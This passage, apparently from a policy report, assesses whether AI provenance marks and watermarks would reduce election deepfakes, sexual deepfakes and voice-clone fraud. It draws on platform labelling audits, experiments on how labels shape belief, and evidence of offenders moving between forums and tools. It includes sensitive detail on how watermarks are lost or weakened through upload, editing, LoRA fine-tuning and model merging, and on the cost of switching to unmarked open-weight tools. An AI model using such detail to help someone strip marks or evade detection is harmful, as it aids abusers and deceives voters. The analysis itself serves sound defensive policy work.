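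A month later, an X account posted a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, traced it to OpenAI's tools by its SynthID watermark. It is a borderline election deepfake because a false picture of a sick senator may have nothing to do with how anyone votes.

The table brings together the cases above for which someone has identified a tool, along with the two Talarico ads:

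| Item | Tool | Evidence for the tool | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Probably ElevenLabs | Forensic comparison | No SynthID watermark |
| Russian voice-overs, 2024 | ElevenLabs | The company's classifier | No SynthID watermark |
| Pro-Russian images, 2025 | Flux | Forensic classifier | Not reported |
| "California voter", 2026 | A Google tool | Logo and watermark | Visible logo and SynthID |
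| McConnell in hospital, 2026 | An OpenAI tool | Watermark | SynthID |
| Republican committee's Talarico ad, 2026 | Unknown | None published | Small visible label; no published test for others |
| Paxton's Talarico ad, 2026 | Unknown | None published | Late visible notice; no published test for others |

Four of the seven items came from companies that are now marking providers. In voice-cloning fraud, by contrast, no prominent case had a confirmed tool. But five of the seven items are in the table only because someone identified the tool, so four in seven is not an estimate of C.

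Watermark checks can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found five apparently real images shared by politicians that Google's detector labelled as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. A few such errors would hardly change an estimate of C, but they matter a lot to a politician whose genuine photograph is labelled fake. They could also make voters more likely to doubt real footage, a problem Walker (2026) describes in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*.

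Asking a chatbot whether a file is AI-generated is even less reliable. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots on election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently disputed conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the file themselves.

### Is the share higher than for sexual images?

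Marking providers probably account for a larger share of election deepfakes than of NCII. Mainstream services generally try to block nudity, but a request for a picture of a politician at a desk, or of a stranger at a ballot box, looks ordinary. A filter that blocked every such picture would also block satire and news illustrations. Many people who make political images want a quick result and don't need the specialised models that people on 4chan use to make sexual ones.

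Tests of safeguards support the same conclusion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got election disinformation from Midjourney, which did worst of the tools tested, in 65% of its attempts, although the company's guidelines prohibited such images. Midjourney's public gallery also already contained images made by real users that could support false claims about elections. Two and a half years later, in tests just before the midterms, Ahmed still found significant flaws in the safeguards of mainstream systems.

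Refusals counter this to some extent. In the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict the candidates on the two main presidential tickets. The number is evidence that many people tried a mainstream tool first, but it doesn't show how many had a harmful purpose, or how many then used a different tool.

Fact-checkers' methods make the direct evidence weaker than it looks. Snopes, a fact-checking site, uses SynthID in nearly all its stories that debunk fake images because it is convenient. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's public checking site, launched in October 2026, recognises only images and videos from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A fact-checker who relies on the site can therefore trace a fake only if it came from one of these four companies.

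Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 fake election images, 30 came from companies that use SynthID, and the watermark survives in 65% of those. The detector would find about 20. If fact-checkers named a tool only for those 20, every image with a named tool would come from a provider that marks its images, whether the true share from such providers (C) was 10%, 30% or 90%. Fact-checkers would also need to report how many images they checked without finding a watermark. If they checked all 100 and reported that 80 had none, the 20 matches would establish that C was at least 20%.

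Research on NCII has the opposite bias, because much of it draws on forums that favour open-weight models. Some of the apparent contrast between NCII and election deepfakes must therefore come from how people gathered the evidence.

Providers who would comply with provenance rules probably account for a larger share of election images than of NCII, mainly because mainstream services are more willing to produce election images. How much larger is unknown. This reasoning is less secure for cloned voices, because the robocall is only one case, and for professional campaign ads, because their makers can afford any software and rarely reveal what they used.

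### False media made without AI

Evidence from 2024 suggests that provenance rules would miss most false political media even if most election deepfakes came from providers who complied. Cheap fakes are misleading images, audio or video made without AI, often by cutting, slowing down or mislabelling real material. The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

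If there are seven non-AI items for every AI item, AI accounts for an eighth of the total. If half of the AI items came from providers that mark their output, a mandate could cover at most a sixteenth of the total, or about 6%. At the Bangladeshi ratio, it could cover less than 2.5% under the same assumption.

These ratios are probably out of date. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the 2024 elections. In ImageWhisperer's collection of fact checks from January to May 2026, AI-generated images, AI-generated videos and deepfake videos together made up about 23% of all claims, if the three categories don't overlap. The two figures cover different platforms and topics, so they don't measure a trend, but AI's share has very likely grown.

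Fakes made without AI can be just as misleading as synthetic ones. In India, the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said in a video that his opponent, Narendra Modi, would not win. Someone cut out the word "not", so Gandhi appeared to predict Modi's victory. Another video used actors to falsely accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Microsoft attributed it to a Russian influence operation, so even a well-funded foreign group does not always use AI.

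Real and synthetic material can also appear side by side. In 2024 Trump shared a set of pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some of the pictures of fans were AI-generated, but two were real photographs of a Trump supporter. It is unclear whether the picture of Swift was made with AI or ordinary editing software. Even perfect provenance marks on the AI images would not have flagged the real photographs, or the picture of Swift if it was made with ordinary software.

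Kapoor and Narayanan argue that crude fakes succeed because people accept claims that fit what they already believe. If that is right, realism adds less to the harm than people assume, and someone deterred by provenance marks could often make the same point with an old video and a false caption. The argument is less convincing for a fabricated scandal about a little-known local candidate, because voters have few prior beliefs about the candidate and there may be no suitable old footage.

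A provenance mandate for AI systems doesn't require a mark on fakes made without AI. California will require signatures from cameras starting in 2028. These could help expose edits like the one to Gandhi's speech, but only if someone found the signed original and compared it with the clip.

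## What a provenance mark does once it is on a harmful file

When a harmful file carries both signed metadata and a watermark, these marks can prevent harm only if at least one survives until software or a person reads it and the result changes what a platform, an investigator or a viewer does. Researchers have tested most of these steps, though usually with harmless files they made themselves.

### Upload, compression and reposting

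Signed metadata is usually the first provenance mark a file loses. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from OpenAI's Sora that carried a C2PA record. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to open.

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their test files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read survived. Someone who saves a clip from one platform and uploads it to another therefore passes on the stripped copy. Only TikTok consistently added its own marks to content it had labelled.

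Showing a file's provenance therefore depends mostly on the watermark, and how well the watermark survives editing depends on the medium. Nemecek and colleagues made five images, five videos and five audio clips, watermarked them with Meta's published methods, and applied two routine edits to each. The detectors still found the watermark in all ten edited images and nine of the ten edited videos, but in only one of the ten edited audio clips. These samples are too small to give precise rates, and other companies' watermarks may do better or worse, but the gap between audio and the other media is too large to explain by chance.

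The best figure for images on a real platform is still the 65% detection rate in Ali's test on X. Few people in that test had a reason to remove the watermark, but offenders may have one. California's law requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, and the EU's requires robustness. Neither sets a measurable threshold, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, so companies can choose their own tests of how well a mark resists removal.

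Public detectors make this harder. Susser and colleagues describe a "detection dilemma" in which the more widely available a detector is, the more people can learn from it about evading detection. The EU and California both require public detectors, which let anyone check a file but make provenance marks somewhat less robust.

### Whether platforms label marked files

Most viewers will never check a file themselves, so a mark's effect depends largely on whether platforms read it and display a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found nine platforms that say they look for such signals.

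Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested five platforms in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second round in March 2026, which used more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues used fewer files, but they came from ten companies' tools.

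| Audit | Sample | Share labelled | Best platform | Worst platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 33% | Pinterest, 55% | Not given |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files | Not given | LinkedIn and Pinterest, 67% | Instagram, 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files | 61% | Instagram, 82% | X, 41% |

Instagram went from worst to best in six months, but the two tests used different files. The March sample included Meta's own AI images, and Meta did not seem to attach C2PA metadata to them at the time. In the September sample, only one of the 17 files came from Meta.

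Results also varied with the combination of generator and platform. In March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. In September, TikTok missed both OpenAI files, and YouTube missed the one it received. X recognised files from Gemini but not those from Adobe, although both had valid C2PA records. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it.

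Two of the September files had no machine-readable mark. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. This is close to a best case, because nobody had edited or reposted the files after they were generated. The researchers waited 24 hours before checking for labels, so the test can't show whether a label would appear before most people had seen a fast-spreading post.

Some labels are easy to miss. In a separate collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of AI labels on Instagram, 82% on YouTube, and all of those on TikTok and X were visible without opening the post's description.

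They then examined 500 of these posts by hand. Searches for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump had turned up 43 deepfakes, and 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. AI Forensics had found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results in June 2025 and on 23% of Instagram's, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

The 33% can be used to estimate roughly how many deepfakes reach a platform with a readable mark. Users added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok themselves. If they also added 40% of the labels on the 14 labelled deepfakes, and the other labels all came from marks that platforms recognise 65% of the time, about 30% of the 43 deepfakes arrived with a readable mark. The sample is tiny, and the true figure would be lower if forensic classifiers produced some of the labels that users didn't add. The share of deepfakes made with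 providers that mark their files could still be higher than 30%, because some files will have lost their marks before upload.

Viewers who want to check a file themselves have had incomplete tools. In August 2026, Indicator, working with WITNESS, examined 13 large providers for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all of the company's own images. Some of the seven may have released one since, because the EU's grace period for existing systems ran until December.

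### Sexual images that everyone knows are fake

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* argues that transparency addresses the wrong problem for sexual images of adults. Many face-swapping and undressing tools make pictures that viewers can recognise as fake, and some tools print "FAKE" or "AI-generated" on them. People also share such pictures with captions saying they don't show the real person. The victims still suffer psychological harm, damaged reputations, financial costs and further abuse, and some withdraw from online life.

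In a study of public attitudes cited in the paper, labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong. The paper uses this study to dispute one deepfake creator's belief that a woman could escape the harm by saying the picture was faked. The study measured moral judgments, not victims' suffering, so it supports only part of the argument. The rest is convincing without an experiment, because the customers of an undressing site already know that its pictures are synthetic, and so did everyone who read Grok's replies on X in January.

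Some of the harm does depend on whether people believe the content is real. An employer who is anonymously sent a nude picture of an employee may take it for a photograph. A surviving mark would help the employee prove that it isn't, provided she could check the picture privately.

The paper accepts that marks may also help with accountability and moderation. The most useful mark for accountability would identify the user's account, as Guan and colleagues propose, though images from models run at home would still lack it. Susser and colleagues warn that such marks would let someone track everything else the user made, and that their value for surveillance could give companies a commercial reason to adopt them.

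Provenance marks are of limited use in deciding what to remove because they don't show whether the person in a picture consented, or even exists. A platform learns much more from a victim's complaint, and can act on it whether a camera or an AI system made the image. Marks could help most when nobody has complained. Software could look for marked sexual images and send them to a human reviewer, who would at least know they were synthetic.

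Instagram's public records suggest that it already treats much synthetic content as a reason to act. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, 9.3% of the moderation decisions Instagram reported under the Digital Services Act between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and it removed or demoted nearly all of that content. It is unclear from the records how often a provenance mark led to the decision. On X, the researchers found four realistic sexual deepfakes with age restrictions, and all four were still online two to four weeks later. Some may have shown consenting or invented people, but recognising the images as sexual did not lead X to remove them.

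### Why a mark can't warn someone on the phone

A scam call carries only sound, so the person who answers it has no file to check and receives no signed metadata. A watermark could travel in the sound, but the victim would need software that runs the right provider's detector during the call and returns a result before they send any money. Someone suspicious enough to record the call and upload it to a detector would do better to hang up and call the relative being impersonated.

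It is also doubtful that the watermark would survive the call. Routine edits defeated most of the audio watermarks that Nemecek and colleagues tested, but they did not test phone calls. A phone connection changes sound in other ways, by narrowing its frequency range and compressing it, and a fraudster who plays a clip through a loudspeaker adds room noise. A brief search found no published test of a commercial speech watermark over a phone line.

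Checking is more practical for an organisation that receives the audio, such as a bank that identifies customers by voice, but false alarms could still easily outnumber real detections. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls a day, ten of which use cloned voices. Five of the ten came from providers that watermark their audio, and one watermark in ten survives. The bank would detect one cloned voice every two days on average. If the detector wrongly flagged one call in 10,000, it would also produce 20 false alarms in that time. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the damaged watermarks.

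Zhao and colleagues list fraud detection among the uses of watermarks, but they mean scam messages that AI tailors to each recipient, not calls. Recorded adverts with a celebrity's cloned voice are still a better target for provenance marks than calls are, but in August 2026 only YouTube, of the four platforms in the September audit, had labels that specifically identified synthetic audio.

### What labels do to political belief

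A provenance mark can justify a label such as "AI-generated", which indicates how an image was made but not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how people interpret that difference by asking 1,354 adults in the EU and the United States to judge social media posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

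When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image was labeled and 82.1% if it wasn't. Labels therefore prevented about one in six mistakes. But participants who saw labels also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

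Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without on a standard measure of this ability, where guessing scores zero. The difference was only just statistically significant. Participants knew they had to judge each claim, so they may have paid more attention to the labels than people do when scrolling.

Psychologists call the extra belief in unlabelled items the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The effect matters in elections because many political fakes involve no AI. At the 2024 ratio of seven non-AI fakes to every AI-generated one, and with equal views for each, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in belief in each of the seven would cancel the labels'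 benefit.

More explicit warnings have larger effects. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. In one of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched different versions and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

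| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Video with the confession inaudible | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, after a false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings. Even some participants who accepted that the video was fake relied on what it showed. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have contributed to this, since participants could have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge.

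A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), also found that warnings work only partly. British participants watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who had never seen the video. In another experiment, reported by PsyPost, fact-checks made participants less likely to believe fabricated videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

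Labels may do even less when the message doesn't depend on looking authentic. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, and labeling the arguments as AI-written did not significantly change how persuasive they were. The experiment used text, but the same may be true of an attack ad in which a synthetic candidate reads the real candidate's old posts.

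Instagram offers a rough example of how the losses combine. It labelled 82% of the September uploads, and 60% of its labels were directly visible, so a marked fake had about an even chance of a visible label. If the label said only "AI-generated" and worked as it did in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, it would remove about 8% of the mistaken beliefs that marked fakes cause. If the label were instead a warning as effective as Clark and Lewandowsky's, it would remove about 31%, but someone would also have to judge that the content is deceptive, because a mark alone can't justify that warning.

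### Weak marks as a measuring instrument

The best case for marks despite these losses is Susser and colleagues' proposal to measure how much synthetic content a whole platform carries.

In an invented example, a platform checks a random sample of 100,000 posts, of which 10% came from marking providers. After compression and editing, the detector recognises only 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 3,900 posts, and almost a quarter of the flags are wrong, so it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. But if the platform knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

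(3.9% − 1%) ÷ (30% − 1%) = 10%

Sampling error would be only about 0.4 percentage points either way. Repeating the measurement each week would show whether the share was rising, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

Susser and colleagues add that a removable mark can still be useful, because the effort of removing it may put off some casual users. Disabling marks on millions of files is also much harder than on one. They expect people to remove marks less often when platforms use them only for monitoring, because the marks then have no consequences for individual posts. Current laws weaken that argument, because platforms use the same marks to label individual posts, which gives people a reason to remove them.

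The method also requires a representative sample, which a platform has but outside researchers usually don't. The count misses unmarked files, so a fall in marked deepfakes could mean that people are making fewer deepfakes or that they have switched to tools that don't mark them. Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks could make policymakers complacent, since they cost little and look like a response to the problem.

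Marks would be more useful for noticing when the safeguards of a provider that marks its output fail. If platforms had counted sexual images by watermark in January, they could have seen a surge from one company's system within hours, wherever people reposted the images. Even a detector that missed most of the images would have registered a 14-fold increase.

### Signatures on real recordings

Signed metadata is better suited to authentic recordings than to fakes, because people who hold an authentic recording usually want to keep its signature. A journalist can store the signed original and show it to anyone who doubts the published copies, even if every platform has stripped the metadata from them.

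Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a politician who dismisses genuine footage as a deepfake during an election may persuade some people. Their false warning lowered guilt ratings for a real confession by almost a point, although a similar warning in a later experiment had no clear effect. Mistaken labels could have the same result, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on human-made work. Someone could also forge an AI watermark on a real photograph. Susser and colleagues explain that most watermarking systems use the same key to add and detect the mark, so anyone who obtained the key could add one.

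A camera's signature would help answer such doubts, but it wouldn't show whether the event was staged. A signature also can't disprove most fakes. Someone who appears in a synthetic nude image or an invented confession has no original recording to produce, because the event never happened.

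## Whether offenders would switch tools, and whether rules can reach open-weight models

Provenance marks may also drive some offenders to unmarked tools, which is the displacement (D) in the formula for a mandate's direct effect. A rational offender would switch if

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that a mark stops the offence, which combines the formula's M, S, K and E. L is what the offender loses if the mark stops the offence, and c is the extra cost of using an unmarked tool. If a fraudster would lose $200 and the mark has a 10% chance of stopping the fraud, switching is worthwhile only if it costs less than $20.

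Better marks therefore have two opposing effects. They stop more of the offenders who stay, but they also give more offenders a reason to leave. In this invented example, every offender would lose $200, and switching costs are spread evenly from zero to a maximum:

| Chance that a mark stops the offence | Switching costs up to $100 | Switching costs up to $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% switch, 8% of offences prevented | 5% switch, 9.5% prevented |
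| 25% | 50% switch, 12.5% prevented | 12.5% switch, 22% prevented |
| 50% | Everyone switches, none prevented | 25% switch, 37.5% prevented |

When offenders can easily switch to unmarked tools, the benefit peaks at marks that work a quarter of the time, and marks that work half the time achieve nothing. When switching is harder, the benefit keeps growing as marks improve. Real offenders don't calculate this precisely, and many probably don't know that marks exist, which would keep D lower than the model predicts.

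### What switching costs

How easily an offender could switch to an unmarked tool depends on the skill, hardware and money it requires and on the quality of its output. For sexual images, most of these requirements are now low. Hawkins and colleagues concluded in 2025 that making a deepfake model took little time, computing power or expertise. Cui and colleagues report that a widely used open-weight image model needs a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while a comparable video model needs 24 GB, more than many users have. They also found a general-use guide to video generation that described how to cut the time per clip from 50 minutes to 5 on consumer hardware. Someone who doesn't want to install anything can pay an undressing service as little as six cents an image.

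Offenders who fear being traced may prefer tools that don't mark their output. But company logs and payment records already give them reason to fear tracing, even without marks, so those who worry most have probably already left the providers that mark output. Those who remain may care less about a mark, or may not have thought about it.

Of the drawbacks of switching to open-weight models, any loss of quality is the hardest to assess. A brief search found no 2026 measurement of the quality gap between open-weight and closed generators for images, video or speech, so the evidence is indirect.

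For images, Hawkins and colleagues credit the Flux models, released in August 2024, with improving open-weight quality, and found a sharp rise in deepfake models that month. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 image models whose developers advertised them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, and compared 170 of them with the general models they were built on. On prompts for each model's speciality, an AI judge scored the specialised models slightly higher for image quality (3.88 against 3.73 out of 5) and clearly higher for harmfulness (3.42 against 3.07). Adapting a model for abuse therefore doesn't seem to make its pictures worse. The test included no closed models, but that comparison matters less for sexual images, because offenders can't use a better generator if it refuses their requests.

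The gap is probably widest for video and narrowest for cloned voices, especially on phone calls. Most of the AI videos on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied lasted five to eight seconds, which is long enough for abuse but short for a fabricated political speech.

The table applies these costs to three kinds of offender. The entries are judgments, not findings:

| | Schoolchild | Fraud ring | State-backed operation |
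|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest unmarked tool | Undressing site or small app | Open-weight voice model or purpose-built tool | Open-weight models on its own servers |
| Cost of switching | A web search and perhaps a few cents | Some setup by one skilled member | Staff time, and perhaps worse video |
| Harm a mark could do to the offender | Very little, because classmates know the picture is fake | Little on a phone call, more in an advert | Exposure of the material as synthetic |
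| Likely response to better marks | Carry on as before | Switch once marks cost it money | Switch when it needs to avoid exposure |

A schoolchild may well look for another tool if a chatbot refuses to make a fake nude of a classmate, but a hidden mark gives them no reason to switch. Fraud rings have the strongest incentive to switch because they can spread the setup cost over many victims. State-backed groups could switch easily, yet the Russian voice-overs and Iranian news stories described earlier came from commercial services that could recognise their own output or users. Evidently, even these groups value convenience, or they don't expect exposure to do much damage. A brief search found no study of fraud rings or state-backed groups changing tools because of marks.

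### After MrDeepFakes closed

The best evidence on displacement comes from sexual deepfakes in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires platforms to remove it on request. A week later, the sexual deepfake market MrDeepFakes shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened next on 4chan and two other forums it calls Website A and Website B.

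They collected weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. For each deepfake section of the forum, they built a synthetic control, which is a forecast made from a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section before the vote. The estimated effect is the difference between the real count and the forecast after the vote.

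To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis with each of the other sections in place of the deepfake section. They measured how far each section diverged from its forecast, relative to the forecast's earlier error. The p-value is the share of all sections for which this measure was at least as large as for the deepfake section. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

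| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from forecast | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active deepfake contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
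| 4chan, posts on a request board | +3,294 | 0.100 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it.

Activity on these forums clearly did not collapse, but it is less clear that the law and the closure caused the increase. Activity on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British enforcement deadline that month. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, the gap between activity and the forecast remained about the same size. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes its counts around the vote harder to interpret.

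The increase is also too large to be easily explained by the closure alone. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts, or roughly 130 a week averaged over its seven years. Website A's deepfake section gained more than five times that number. AI tools were improving throughout the period, and a forecast based on ordinary pornography would not account for any resulting growth. On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose while those tagged "Fakes" showed no clear change. We would expect this pattern if better tools were driving the growth, although some users may have changed their tags.

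The study's main limitation for assessing a provenance mandate is that it measured movement between forums, not between tools. Someone who used to post on MrDeepFakes could have kept the same software and uploaded the results elsewhere. The study also ended before the Act's removal duty for platforms began in May 2026, so it can't show how offenders respond to those removals.

### After Civitai banned models of real people

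Civitai's ban is a closer test because it removed tools. In May 2025 the site banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had earlier counted 33,804 of these add-on models among 221,304 items on the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

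If both counts are about right, roughly 15% of the banned models reappeared there. The ban may therefore have made many of them harder to get, though people may have saved the most popular ones first, and other copies may exist elsewhere. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the archived models were easy to locate with a public search tool.

Wang and colleagues found an even faster response to an earlier Civitai rule change, when the site tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025. The next day, one archive site added 79% of the prohibited models it added that month, all of them from Civitai. Across the eight sites studied, about 12% of the prohibited models were still accessible after their original site banned them.

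Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy influenced developers' choice of platform. But the archive consists of links and copies from other sites, so bulk copying seems more likely than thousands of developers deciding separately to move. The archive's stored files on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study offered a real person's likeness, so most of this copying involved other material.

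A few people can therefore make switching easier for everyone else. A schoolchild doesn't need to know how to preserve a banned model if an archivist has saved it and a website operator lets users run it by clicking a button.

### Determined offenders or opportunists

These events could mean that offenders always find another way, so a mandate affects only the careless ones. Ding and colleagues compare current policy to whack-a-mole, in which one app or model disappears and another quickly takes its place. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. In *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, the British victim-support charity SWGfL welcomed the site's closure but called it "only one small brick removed from a towering wall".

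*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) finds similar adaptation in the 4chan and Reddit posts described earlier. One 4chan user wrote that after Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones". Others said they had moved more extreme images to an encrypted messaging app because they believed US law didn't cover it.

The other reading is that most offenders are opportunists, and that even a small obstacle stops many of them. Each new thread on the 4chan forum linked to the same guides for making images, yet users still posted 17,702 requests for someone else to make them. Most had evidently not taken even the free route to a tool that leaves its images unmarked. On Reddit, one app dominated the promotion of undressing apps until October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel the credits that users earned by recruiting customers. Mentions of the app then fell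 sharply. The effect on abuse is unknown, because some users moved to competitors and Medeiros and colleagues counted promotion, not images.

Each reading is probably right about some offenders, so the answer depends on how much harm each group causes. Experts are few, but they post a disproportionate share of the images on forums and make tools that others use. Opportunists are far more numerous, as the surge on Grok showed, and many would probably not install a model at home.

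However, the opportunist reading supports removals and refusals much more than it supports marks. Closing a site or blocking a request obstructs offenders immediately, but a marked tool works as well as before for anyone who doesn't care about the mark. D may therefore be low for NCII simply because marks pose so little threat. For fraud, D could rise quickly if banks and platforms began to act on marks, because the offenders are organised and can buy or build a substitute.

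### Building a watermark into the model

If offenders switch to open-weight models, lawmakers could try to require those models to mark their own output. Users can turn off a watermark that is added by separate software, as with the speech models described earlier. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that this can take as little as deleting one line of code. Developers could instead train the model to include the watermark in everything it produces.

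Most image generators first produce a compressed description of the picture, which a second network, the decoder, turns into pixels. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), the best-known watermarking method, Stable Signature, retrains the decoder to include a fixed message in every picture.

Rebuffi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first trained one network to hide a 64-bit message in a picture's compressed description and another to read it from the finished picture, even after cropping, compression or changes in brightness. They then retrained either the generator or the decoder to imitate the watermarked examples, so that the model no longer needed a separate marking step.

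On one research model, the watermark reader recovered an average of 94.8% of the watermark's bits across a range of edits when the watermark was in the generator, and 96.8% when it was in the decoder. Guessing would give 50%. Pictures from the watermarked generator scored almost as well on a standard quality measure as unmarked ones (10.90 against 10.66, where lower is better).

The watermark was much less secure once someone modified the model. The researchers trained a LoRA, the kind of small add-on described earlier, on just 50 unmarked pictures. The watermark reader then recovered 82% of the bits after gentle training and 70% after more aggressive training. For a second type of generator, recovery fell to 76% and 65%.

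Even 70% isn't a complete loss, but it makes detection unreliable, because it corresponds to about 45 of the 64 bits and the detector in the opening example required 56. If the bits are independent, lowering the threshold to 45 would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,300, far too many for a platform with millions of uploads.

People who want prohibited images routinely use such add-ons. LoRAs made up 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues identified. Ordinary customisation could therefore weaken the watermark even if nobody tried to remove it. A watermark in the decoder survives changes to the generator, but it disappears if the user substitutes an unmarked decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues tested only image models and left video for future work. A brief search found no equivalent test for open-weight speech models.

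Research on text models supports the same conclusion, though the techniques differ. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that merging, or combining the weights of several models, largely removes built-in watermarks. Training the watermark to withstand merging raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average for one merging method, and by up to 51. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after a model is retrained to follow instructions, its watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in its answers to instructions. Developers can make these watermarks more durable, but a watermark that survives one modification may not survive another.

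### How the duty on model developers weakened

The EU's Code of Practice nearly included a duty of this kind. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the first draft from December 2025 recommended that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, to make compliance easier for businesses that use the models. Conventus Law (2026) reports that Measure 1.4 of the second draft made marking at the model level an obligation for signatories.

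The European Commission's draft Guidelines of May 2026 only encouraged it, and so did the final Code in June. A brief search found no published explanation from the drafters. A likely reason is that Article 50 applies to systems, so a requirement in a Code meant to demonstrate compliance with that article would have gone further than the law.

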